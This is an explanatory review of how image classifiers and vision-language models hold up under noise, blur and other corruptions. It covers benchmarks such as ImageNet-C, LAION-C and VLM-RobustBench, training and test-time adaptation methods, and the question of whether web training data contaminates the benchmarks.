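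A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to a boundary of any shape. It implies that if 1 percent of the noisy copies in this example are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the original photograph. It also doesn't imply that an attacker can cause an error by changing one pixel, because the shortest route to the boundary may involve changing thousands of pixels.

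Laugros and colleagues dispute a broader connection between robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary corruptions. They measured the share of accuracy each network kept under ten ordinary changes, including noise, blur, contrast and rotation. Training against a gradient attack raised this share from 81 to 95 percent under Gaussian noise and from 78 to 94 percent under blur, but lowered it from 87 to 75 percent under reduced contrast. The average over all ten stayed at 85 percent. The gain on noise is what Ford and colleagues would predict, and the loss on contrast resembles the effect of training with noise. The connection therefore seems to hold for noise but does not extend to every corruption.

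Training on the ten ordinary changes did not protect against attacks either. When the attacker had access to the weights, the simplest attack left both the ordinary network and the specially trained one with 2 percent of their accuracy. But these attacks were large. On a 224 × 224 photograph, even the weakest would have a length of about 1.9, eight times the distance to the boundary in the worked example. Training could therefore have moved the boundary several times further away and still not stopped them.

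Because of this connection, researchers can also test defences with random noise, which takes little computation. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had already failed against better attacks, and found that none had improved accuracy on noisy images. This test could have raised doubts about them much earlier.

### Unstable features inside the network

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, traced corruptions through the layers of a ResNet-18. For each filter, they compared its output $z$ for a clean picture $x$ with its output $\hat{z}$ for a corrupted version $h(x)$:

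$$D = \frac{\|z - \hat{z}\|}{\|x - h(x)\|}$$

$D$ divides the change in the filter's output by the change in the picture, both after normalization. Yang and colleagues call a feature robust if $D$ is below a threshold. The share of robust features fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones under both Gaussian noise and fog. This suggests that both high- and low-frequency corruptions can have a growing effect as they pass through the network.

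To test whether stable features are also useful, Yang and colleagues ranked the filters in the network's first stage by stability. They then switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half and retrained only the final layer on clean images. Keeping the more stable half gave the network a smaller gap between its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. This was consistent across 15 types of corruption, although a smaller gap can also result from lower accuracy on clean images.

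They then developed a training method that repeatedly replaces less stable filters with altered copies of stable ones, such as copies with flipped weights. The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, leaving most of the errors on corrupted images, and also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 75.7 to 74.5 percent.

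## Training and adapting models to withstand corruptions

Several methods reduce errors on corrupted images more than replacing unstable filters does. Most of them change the training images or adapt the network to the images it processes in use.

### Remedies in the 2019 benchmark paper

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had an mCE of 76.7. One of their simplest remedies was contrast equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values within each small region of an image before the network receives it. This restores some contrast to washed-out regions, and a limit on the effect keeps faint noise from becoming strong. After five more passes through training images processed this way, the network's mCE fell to 74.5, and its error on clean images also fell slightly.

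Adding restyled pictures to the training set lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) to 69.3. Using a better network helped at least as much. ResNeXt-50 had an mCE of 68.2, although its error on clean images was only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and to an attacked copy of it. Other researchers had already defeated this method as a defence against attacks, but it cut the average flip probability by 41 percent on Tiny ImageNet-P, a version of ImageNet-P with smaller pictures. The improvement makes sense because the training rewards a network for giving the same answer to slightly different pictures.

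### AugMix

Training on a fixed distortion may teach a network to handle only that distortion. Applying many random operations in a row gives more variety, but the picture soon becomes unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead blend several lightly altered copies of each training image:

1. The program makes three copies and applies a chain of one to three random operations to each. The operations include rotation, sideways movement and posterising, which reduces the number of shades.
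2. It averages the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. It blends this average with the original image in a random proportion.

The result is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where $c_i$ is a chain of operations, $w_i$ is its weight and $m$ is the share of the original. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 40, 120 and 200 in the three copies. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the copies average 144. If $m$ is 0.5, the final value is 122.

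The program does this twice for each image, then runs the network on the original and both blends. The training loss has a term for the correct label and a term for consistency:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}, p_{\text{mix1}}, p_{\text{mix2}})$$

Here each $p$ is the network's list of probabilities for one of the three pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three lists are from their average. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 90 percent for the original and 60 percent for both blends, with the rest on "cat", the divergence is about 0.05. It is zero if all three lists are identical. A network could reach zero by giving every picture the same probabilities, but the first term penalises wrong labels.

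Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the benchmark, including changes in brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur. They also tested each part of the method on CIFAR-10-C and found that most of the gain came from the variety of the training images. An ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9 percent. Training on single random chains lowered it to 17.0 percent, blending the chains then lowered it to 13.1 percent, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2 percent.

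AugMix also brought networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. Averaged over four networks, the typical gap between the two on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9 to 22.4 percent. The starting score of 80.6 is worse than the usual 76.7, and the AugMix network trained for an unusually long 180 passes through the data. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with AugMix and measured an mCE of 72.8, only about four points better than their ordinary network. Shorter training may explain part of the difference.

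### DeepAugment and training with noise

AugMix uses operations chosen by hand. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which produces less predictable distortions. DeepAugment passes each picture through a network that outputs another picture, and damages that network as it runs, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the object, but with altered colours and textures.

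Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to compress pictures and one to enlarge them, and trained ResNet-50 on the clean images and both distorted sets. This lowered its mCE to 60.4. The mCE was higher with only one distorted set, at 67.0 for the compression network and 64.0 for the enlarging one. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the mCE to 53.6.

Adding Gaussian noise to training images is an even simpler method. In earlier experiments, training InceptionV3 this way only slightly improved its results on the released ImageNet-C files. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) had more success with ResNet-50 in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started from a trained network, added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and tuned its strength. The noise that worked best had a standard deviation of about 127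 levels out of 255, stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in the benchmark. Training with it lowered the mCE to 64.

They then let a small second network learn the noise that caused the most errors, while the classifier learned to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, $\phi$ is the noise network's weights, and $p_\phi$ is the distribution of noise it produces, with the overall size of the noise held fixed. Unlike an ordinary attack, this noise does not depend on the picture, but it was still much more harmful than Gaussian noise. The median size needed to change an ordinary ResNet-50's answer was 16 for this noise and 39 for Gaussian noise. The program periodically restarted the noise network and kept samples from earlier versions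 so that the classifier stayed robust to them. This method, adversarial noise training (ANT), reached an mCE of 62.

The table compares these methods on ResNet-50. The last row is for training against attacks that change every colour value slightly.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Restyled and original images | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 |
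| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 64 |
| ANT | 24.0 | 62 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 |

The scores for Gaussian noise training and ANT overstate how broadly those methods protect a model, because three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. Without those three, training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy from 42.3 to 47.1 percent, while AugMix raised it to 50.4 percent. AugMix therefore protected better against blur, weather and digital damage, despite its slightly worse mCE. Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy in fog by about two percentage points, which is consistent with the frequency account.

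### Adversarial training and corruptions

Adversarial training makes networks much less accurate on foggy images. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 5.8 percent on these images, compared with 45.8 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 39.1 to 7.8 percent. It rose from 44.8 to 53.4 percent on pixelated images and by three percentage points on JPEG-compressed images, but the average over all corruptions fell from 39.2 to 29.1 percent.

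Much of that fall reflects the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images, which was only 60.5 percent. The network kept about 48 percent of that accuracy on corrupted images, against 52 percent for the ordinary network. This fits the finding by Laugros and colleagues that adversarial training left the average share of accuracy kept on corrupted images unchanged.

Adversarial training makes a model's answers more stable. In the AugMix experiments on CIFAR-10-P, the small-image version of ImageNet-P, it reduced the average flip probability from 4.3 to 2.2 percent. But it also raised the error on clean images from 5.4 to 17.3 percent. AugMix achieved a lower flip probability, 1.6 percent, without that increase in error.

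### Resemblance between training and test distortions

AugMix averages several shifted copies of a picture, which produces something that looks like blur even though AugMix applies none. Mintun tested whether such similarities between training images and corrupted images explain the gains in robustness. Networks trained on shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 images did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better.

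To measure resemblance, Mintun ran altered and unaltered images through an ordinary network and averaged the difference in its last hidden layer. This gives a list of numbers $f(t)$ for each operation $t$. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's distortions and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The formula uses the closest distortion because a few relevant examples can be enough. When the training distortions were a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

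Mintun then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on a corruption when their training distortions were closer to it. Brightness was an exception, possibly because brightness varies so much between images.

These results cast doubt on whether it is enough to exclude the test corruptions from training. Solarising, which inverts bright tones, is a different operation from impulse noise, but both put bright pixels in the picture, and training on one helps with the other. Mintun therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), from ten new corruptions that are far from the original 15 on this measure. Several methods with good ImageNet-C scores did much worse on it, although some still beat ordinary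 training.

The table gives a more recent comparison, all on ResNet-50s, from Yang and colleagues' tests for *Suppress and Diversify*. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and Suppress and Diversify replaces unstable filters.

| Training | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-C̄, mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 72.4 | 78.2 |
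| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 68.1 | 75.4 |

AugMix performed better here than Mintun's warning might suggest, and Mixup helped more on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Replacing unstable filters fits that warning better, since it gained 4.3 points on the original benchmark but only 1.2 on the new one. Adding it to AugMix improved the score on the original benchmark but slightly worsened it on the new one.

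Augmentation can also fail to help when test pictures differ from the training pictures in ways other than corruption. *ImageNet-D* (2024) reports that DeepAugment lowered a network's accuracy on objects in computer-generated pictures from about 10.2 to 9.4 percent, although it had improved the same network's mean corruption error (mCE) by more than 11 points.

### Adapting batch normalisation

All these methods prepare a network before anyone knows which corruption it will meet. Test-time adaptation instead uses the incoming pictures, without their labels. The simplest version changes batch normalisation, which many networks apply after each convolutional layer:

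$$\text{output} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $z$ is a filter's output, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's outputs, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. After training, a network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training images, even if a corruption has changed the filter's typical output.

Suppose a filter's outputs had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, but fog lowers these to 4 and 2. An output of 6 is above average for a foggy picture. If the layer normalizes it with the training statistics, it computes (6 − 10)/4 = −1, as if the output were below average. With the statistics of the foggy pictures, it computes (6 − 4)/2 = +1.

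Statistics from a handful of pictures are unreliable, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, blended the old ones (subscript $s$) with those of $n$ incoming images (subscript $t$):

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

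The constant $N$ sets the weight of the training statistics, which are treated as if they came from $N$ images. With $N = 16$ and 48 foggy pictures, the statistics from the foggy pictures get three quarters of the weight. The blended mean is 5.5 and the blended variance is 7, so an output of 6 becomes about +0.2. With only four foggy pictures, the training statistics get most of the weight, and the same output becomes about −0.8.

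Without any retraining, adapting the statistics lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, about as much as ANT did. It also lowered the mCE of a network already made robust by training with DeepAugment and AugMix, from 53.6 to 45.4. But an adapted network has an advantage over others in the benchmark, because it receives many pictures with the same corruption before it classifies them. A system that receives single, unrelated photographs would not have this information.

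### Entropy minimisation and its failures

Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, also adjusts the constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it makes the network's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

After each batch, Tent slightly adjusts the network's normalization constants to lower the average entropy of its predictions. A prediction of 60 percent "dog" and 40 percent "cat" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90 and 10 percent has an entropy of 0.33. The adjustment helps if the network's first guess is usually right, because evidence from clear pictures then improves its answers to unclear ones.

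Yang and colleagues compared eight such methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the network adapting continually. Average accuracy was 31.5 percent when only the normalisation statistics changed and 37.3 percent with Tent. The best method, which uses a slowly changing average of the network's past weights as a teacher, reached 42.2 percent.

Adaptation can also do harm. Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, identified small batches, mixed corruptions and an uneven mix of classes as common causes of failure. The normalisation formula makes it easy to see why:

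- **Small batches.** If the mean output varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 4, an average over 64 pictures is typically off by 0.5, but an average over four is off by 2.
- **Mixed corruptions.** Suppose fog lowers a filter's mean from 10 to 4 and another corruption raises it to 16. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 10, so the mean does not change and neither group gets the correction it needs.
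- **Uneven classes.** If every picture in a batch shows a dog, a filter that responds to fur has a high mean. Subtracting that mean removes some of the evidence for "dog".

Entropy minimisation also carries a risk over long use. If the network wrongly prefers "cat" at 60 percent, Tent pushes it towards greater confidence in "cat", and the altered constants affect its predictions for every later picture. Entropy does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a network that labels every picture "cat" with full confidence has the lowest possible entropy. Niu and colleagues found that adaptation could collapse to a single label in this way. Their remedy, SAR, ignores pictures that would cause unreliable updates and resets the network when it detects a collapse. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SAR reached 37.8 percent, barely better than Tent, but that test presented one type of corruption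 at a time, not the mixed batches SAR was designed for.

### Robustness early in training

Most recent training methods leave a network's first layers almost as sensitive to corruptions as before. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* by training simple classifiers on the values inside ResNet-50. AugMix and Mixup narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the shallow ones.

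They then followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared its internal values for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. In the first layers, these values were most similar early in training and became less similar later, especially under severe corruptions. To test whether this mattered, they took the first layers from different stages of training, froze them and retrained the rest of the network. The training loss rose less steeply with changes to the input when the frozen layers came from early in training.

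Yang and colleagues developed two training methods from this. The first stops updating the early layers after an early point in training. The second saves a copy of those layers, restores it later in training, and then lets them change only slowly. Neither adds anything to the finished network. The first method raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 42.5 percent, and the second raised it to 43.1 percent. Combining the second method with strong augmentation raised it to 46.5 percent.

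The gains again depend on which corruptions are tested. With AugMix, restoring the early layers improved the mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7 to 68.9 but worsened it on Mintun's corruptions from 74.0 to 75.1. Accuracy on clean images fell by two points.

Yang and colleagues varied when they froze ResNet-18's first layers and found that freezing them at the very start of training worked at least as well as waiting. Those layers would still have had their random starting weights, so they could not have learned anything robust. The benefit of freezing may therefore come less from preserving what these layers learn early than from preventing them from fitting fine detail in clean images.

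Newer networks and training recipes have brought larger gains than either method. *Suppress and Diversify* reports an mCE of 66.5 and a clean accuracy of 80.7 percent for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that uses stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-Base, a larger convolutional network, had an mCE of 53.6 and a clean accuracy of 84.0 percent. Its mCE matches that of a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, and its clean accuracy is about eight points higher. Replacing ConvNeXt's unstable filters lowered its mCE further, to 50.7, but also reduced clean accuracy by about one point.

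## Corruptions and models trained on web images

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on ImageNet or smaller collections. Many newer models are first trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and the best of them make far fewer errors on ImageNet-C. But web images are often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so the training data may already include the benchmark's corruptions.

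### Recent scores on ImageNet-C

*DINOv3* (2025) introduced a vision transformer of the same name and compared it with other large models. The paper kept each model's weights fixed, trained only a final linear layer on clean ImageNet photographs, and measured errors on ImageNet-C.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 2025 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
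| PEcore | 2025 | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AIMv2 | 2024 | 87.9 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 2024 | 87.9 | 33.0 |

The last column is presumably the mCE. If so, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet, and its score is well below the 53.6 of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, though DINOv3 is a far larger model.

Clean accuracy does not explain the ranking. PEcore and SigLIP 2 were slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but made more errors on corrupted ones. DINOv2, the oldest model in the table, beat SigLIP 2 by six points on ImageNet-C despite being almost two points less accurate on clean images. The two DINO models learned from images alone, while the others also learned from text, so a model evidently doesn't need captions to become robust to these corruptions.

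Training on web images doesn't guarantee a good score either. CLIP was trained to match web images with their captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text fits best. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 25.7 percent, from 13.0 percent with Gaussian noise to 55.0 percent with altered brightness. A method that adapts CLIP to the incoming pictures raised the average to 26.3 percent. CLIP normally classifies without any training on ImageNet's labels, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

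In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly harmed CLIP from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Only these two corruptions consistently lowered accuracy across versions of the model. Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models and found that the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur, as cited in Erol's *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### Corruptions in the training data

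Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good ImageNet-C score may now reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Several of the models they tested had been trained on LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web images. The paper presents three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for such models.

A search of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily found similar pictures for all four groups of corruptions. A model could therefore have trained on such pictures, but the search did not measure how common they are or how much a model learns from them.

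The next piece of evidence is that a newer benchmark, LAION-C, is harder than ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues built it from artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. When they tested models on both benchmarks using the same 16 broad classes, scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the top, while scores on LAION-C varied widely. But a test can also be hard because its pictures contain less information, and Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a medium-sized transformer could only guess. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9 percent accuracy on LAION-C with 16 labels, while an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 39 percent on ImageNet-C with 1,000 labels. Neither network was trained on web collections, so such training cannot be the only reason LAION-C is harder.

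The third comparison uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the averages $\mu$ of those numbers and on how they vary together, $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Computed with a CLIP model, the FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, and the FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40. This is the most direct of the three comparisons, but the FID also depends on what the pictures show and how strong the distortions are. Isolating the effect of the distortions would also require the FID for the same photographs without them.

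Together, these results are good evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. They don't show how much of a model's ImageNet-C score comes from familiarity. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, once on a full web collection and once on the same collection with the corrupted images removed.

There is also some evidence that the gains on ImageNet-C are real. Li and colleagues ranked 40 models that were at least 60 percent accurate on ImageNet-C and found a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. If there are no ties, this means that when two of these models are picked at random, the one that does better on ImageNet-C also does better on LAION-C about 83 percent of the time.

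### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C starts with 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 classes such as "dog", "boat" and "chair". Li and colleagues left out photographs that showed objects from more than one class. They applied six distortions at five strengths to each of the 4,368 photographs, which gives 131,040 pictures.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest setting |
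|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour | Squares 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Slides random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 rectangles |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
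| Stickers | Pastes on 16 × 16 pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |

Some of these effects exist on the web. Photographic mosaics are a popular novelty, and Li and colleagues based the Glitched distortion on a public program for making glitch art. They claim that such pictures are rare, which is more plausible than the claim that models have never seen any.

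At the mildest setting, Stickers cover 66 percent of the object and Geometric Shapes cover 62 percent. At the strongest setting, both cover more than 90 percent. A correct answer may then depend on the background, such as open water behind a boat.

### How people and classifiers compare

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, then asked 19 university students to classify the same kinds of pictures. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had another two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned small cash bonuses for accuracy. Each student classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They practised with other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test.

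The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on 48,000 of the pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. The "best classifier" column shows the highest score for each distortion among the 16 classifiers with detailed published results.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | Best classifier | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
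|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 53.1 | 98.6 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

The best classifiers roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and did much better on the other three. In the 2018 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, people had beaten networks on almost every distortion. The most accurate classifier on LAION-C was EVA-G, a large transformer that averaged 67.5 percent.

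The small differences on the first three distortions mean little. Each student spent half the session on one distortion and half on another, so only about six people saw each distortion and each person's score is based on 300 pictures. A score of 58 percent has a margin of error of almost six points either way. Comparing the best of about six people with the best of many classifiers also favours the classifiers. But the leads on Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard, of 41 and 35 points, are much too large to explain this way.

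Li and colleagues suggest that models such as EVA do well on covered pictures because they trained by filling in missing parts of images. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which trained in a similar way, was 43.8 percent accurate on Stickers but only 11.8 percent on Geometric Shapes, where it did worse than ResNet-50.

Web images were not always necessary for a good score. A medium-sized transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet collections averaged 47.1 percent, the same as the average person. A transformer of similar size first trained on LAION averaged 36.4 percent, although its larger patches may have put it at a disadvantage.

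To find out whether people and models err on the same pictures, Li and colleagues calculated error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If a person is right on 60 percent of pictures and a model on 80 percent, they would agree on 56 percent by chance (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 70 percent, $\kappa$ is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32.

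The highest measured value was only about 0.45, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. That is plausible, but a difference in accuracy also limits $\kappa$. In the example, the person and the model could agree on at most 80 percent of pictures, so $\kappa$ could not exceed 0.55. Because no two students saw the same picture, the experiment also can't measure how consistent people's errors are with one another.

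GPT-4o averaged 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent, both above the average person's score. When the models explained their answers, they sometimes described things that were not there or mistook the small pictures for the large one. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because of butterflies in the tiles. These scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current systems.

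### Training on the new distortions

Classifiers might score poorly on LAION-C only because the distortions destroyed all the useful information in the images. To check this, Li and colleagues took a large transformer trained on LAION and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. They then tested it on LAION-C, which uses different photographs.

| Pictures | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
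|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Clean ImageNet images, same 16 classes | 99.8 | 99.2 |

At the strongest Vertical Lines setting, accuracy rose from 19 to 90 percent, so most of those pictures still held enough information to be classified. At the strongest Mosaic setting, accuracy rose only from 15 to 48 percent, so some of those pictures may be impossible to classify.

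This experiment gives a minimum for how much information remains, since better training might extract more. It doesn't prove that the object is still visible. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on clues that people would not use.

The result also supports their objection to ImageNet-C. Training on the distortions raised accuracy by 43 points on Stickers and 42 on Vertical Lines, so familiarity with a distortion can raise scores substantially. But this training concentrated on the exact distortions in the test. A model trained on billions of web images, with only an occasional blurred photograph among them, would probably gain less.

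LAION-C's distortions will stay unfamiliar to models only if developers keep them out of training, as Li and colleagues request. Other researchers already use them to test methods that let a model adapt to a distortion during the test, as in *Back to Source* (2026).

### Separating vision from guessing

Vision-language models can answer some questions about a picture correctly without using the picture. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana. A model that guesses will seem robust to corruptions because damaging the picture does not affect its answer.

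Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this by asking the same multiple-choice questions with the picture removed. They define a model's visual gain as

$$\text{visual gain} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. They then express the damage from a corruption as a share of that gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{visual gain}}$$

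This measure differs from the relative Corruption Error in ImageNet-C, which compares a network with AlexNet. Here, a value of 100 percent means the corrupted picture is no more useful to the model than no picture at all.

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, answered 88.4 percent of questions correctly with the picture and 40.2 percent without it on MMBench, a test of general visual understanding. The most harmful corruption lowered its score by 26.3 points, or 55 percent of the 48.2 points gained from having the picture. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects, the model scored 31.5 percent with the picture and 24.4 percent without it. The most harmful corruption lowered that score by only 7.4 points, but this was more than the entire gain of 7.1 points. The model was hardly using the pictures on MMMU-Pro, so the smaller drop there is not evidence that it was more robust.

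A model that reasons longer can answer more questions about a picture correctly, but it can also lose more accuracy when the picture is corrupted. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 35 percent of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly when it replied directly, and its "Thinking" version answered 50 percent. Under the strongest enlargement of the picture, both fell to 26 or 27 percent, close to the 24 percent that the direct version got with no picture, so longer reasoning did not make up for the lost visual information.

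### Resampling and elastic distortion

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion weights each. They used 49 kinds of change, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. The table gives the average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for six corruptions at their strongest setting. It covers the nine models that replied directly.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
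|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging ("upsample") | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Strong JPEG compression, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture, lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. Larger size helped little, since the Qwen model with 30 billion weights had as many severe failures on MMBench as the one with 4 billion.

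Saxena and colleagues suggest the models are fragile because they process pictures in patches. Elastic distortion bends the outlines inside each patch, and resampling replaces the original pixels with interpolated ones, so the patches no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. Noise, compression and changes in brightness leave every part of the object in place. This explanation fits the results in the table, but Saxena and colleagues did not test it, for instance by comparing models with and without patches.

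The result for enlarging may have a simpler cause. The published settings list only interpolation and an enlargement of up to six times in each direction. If the program cropped the enlarged picture to its original size, as little as 1/36 of the scene would remain, and no model could answer questions about the rest.

Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. These changes, which Saxena and colleagues call trivial, can alter the correct answer to a question about colour or about left and right, and mirrored writing is hard for people to read too. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of the altered picture.

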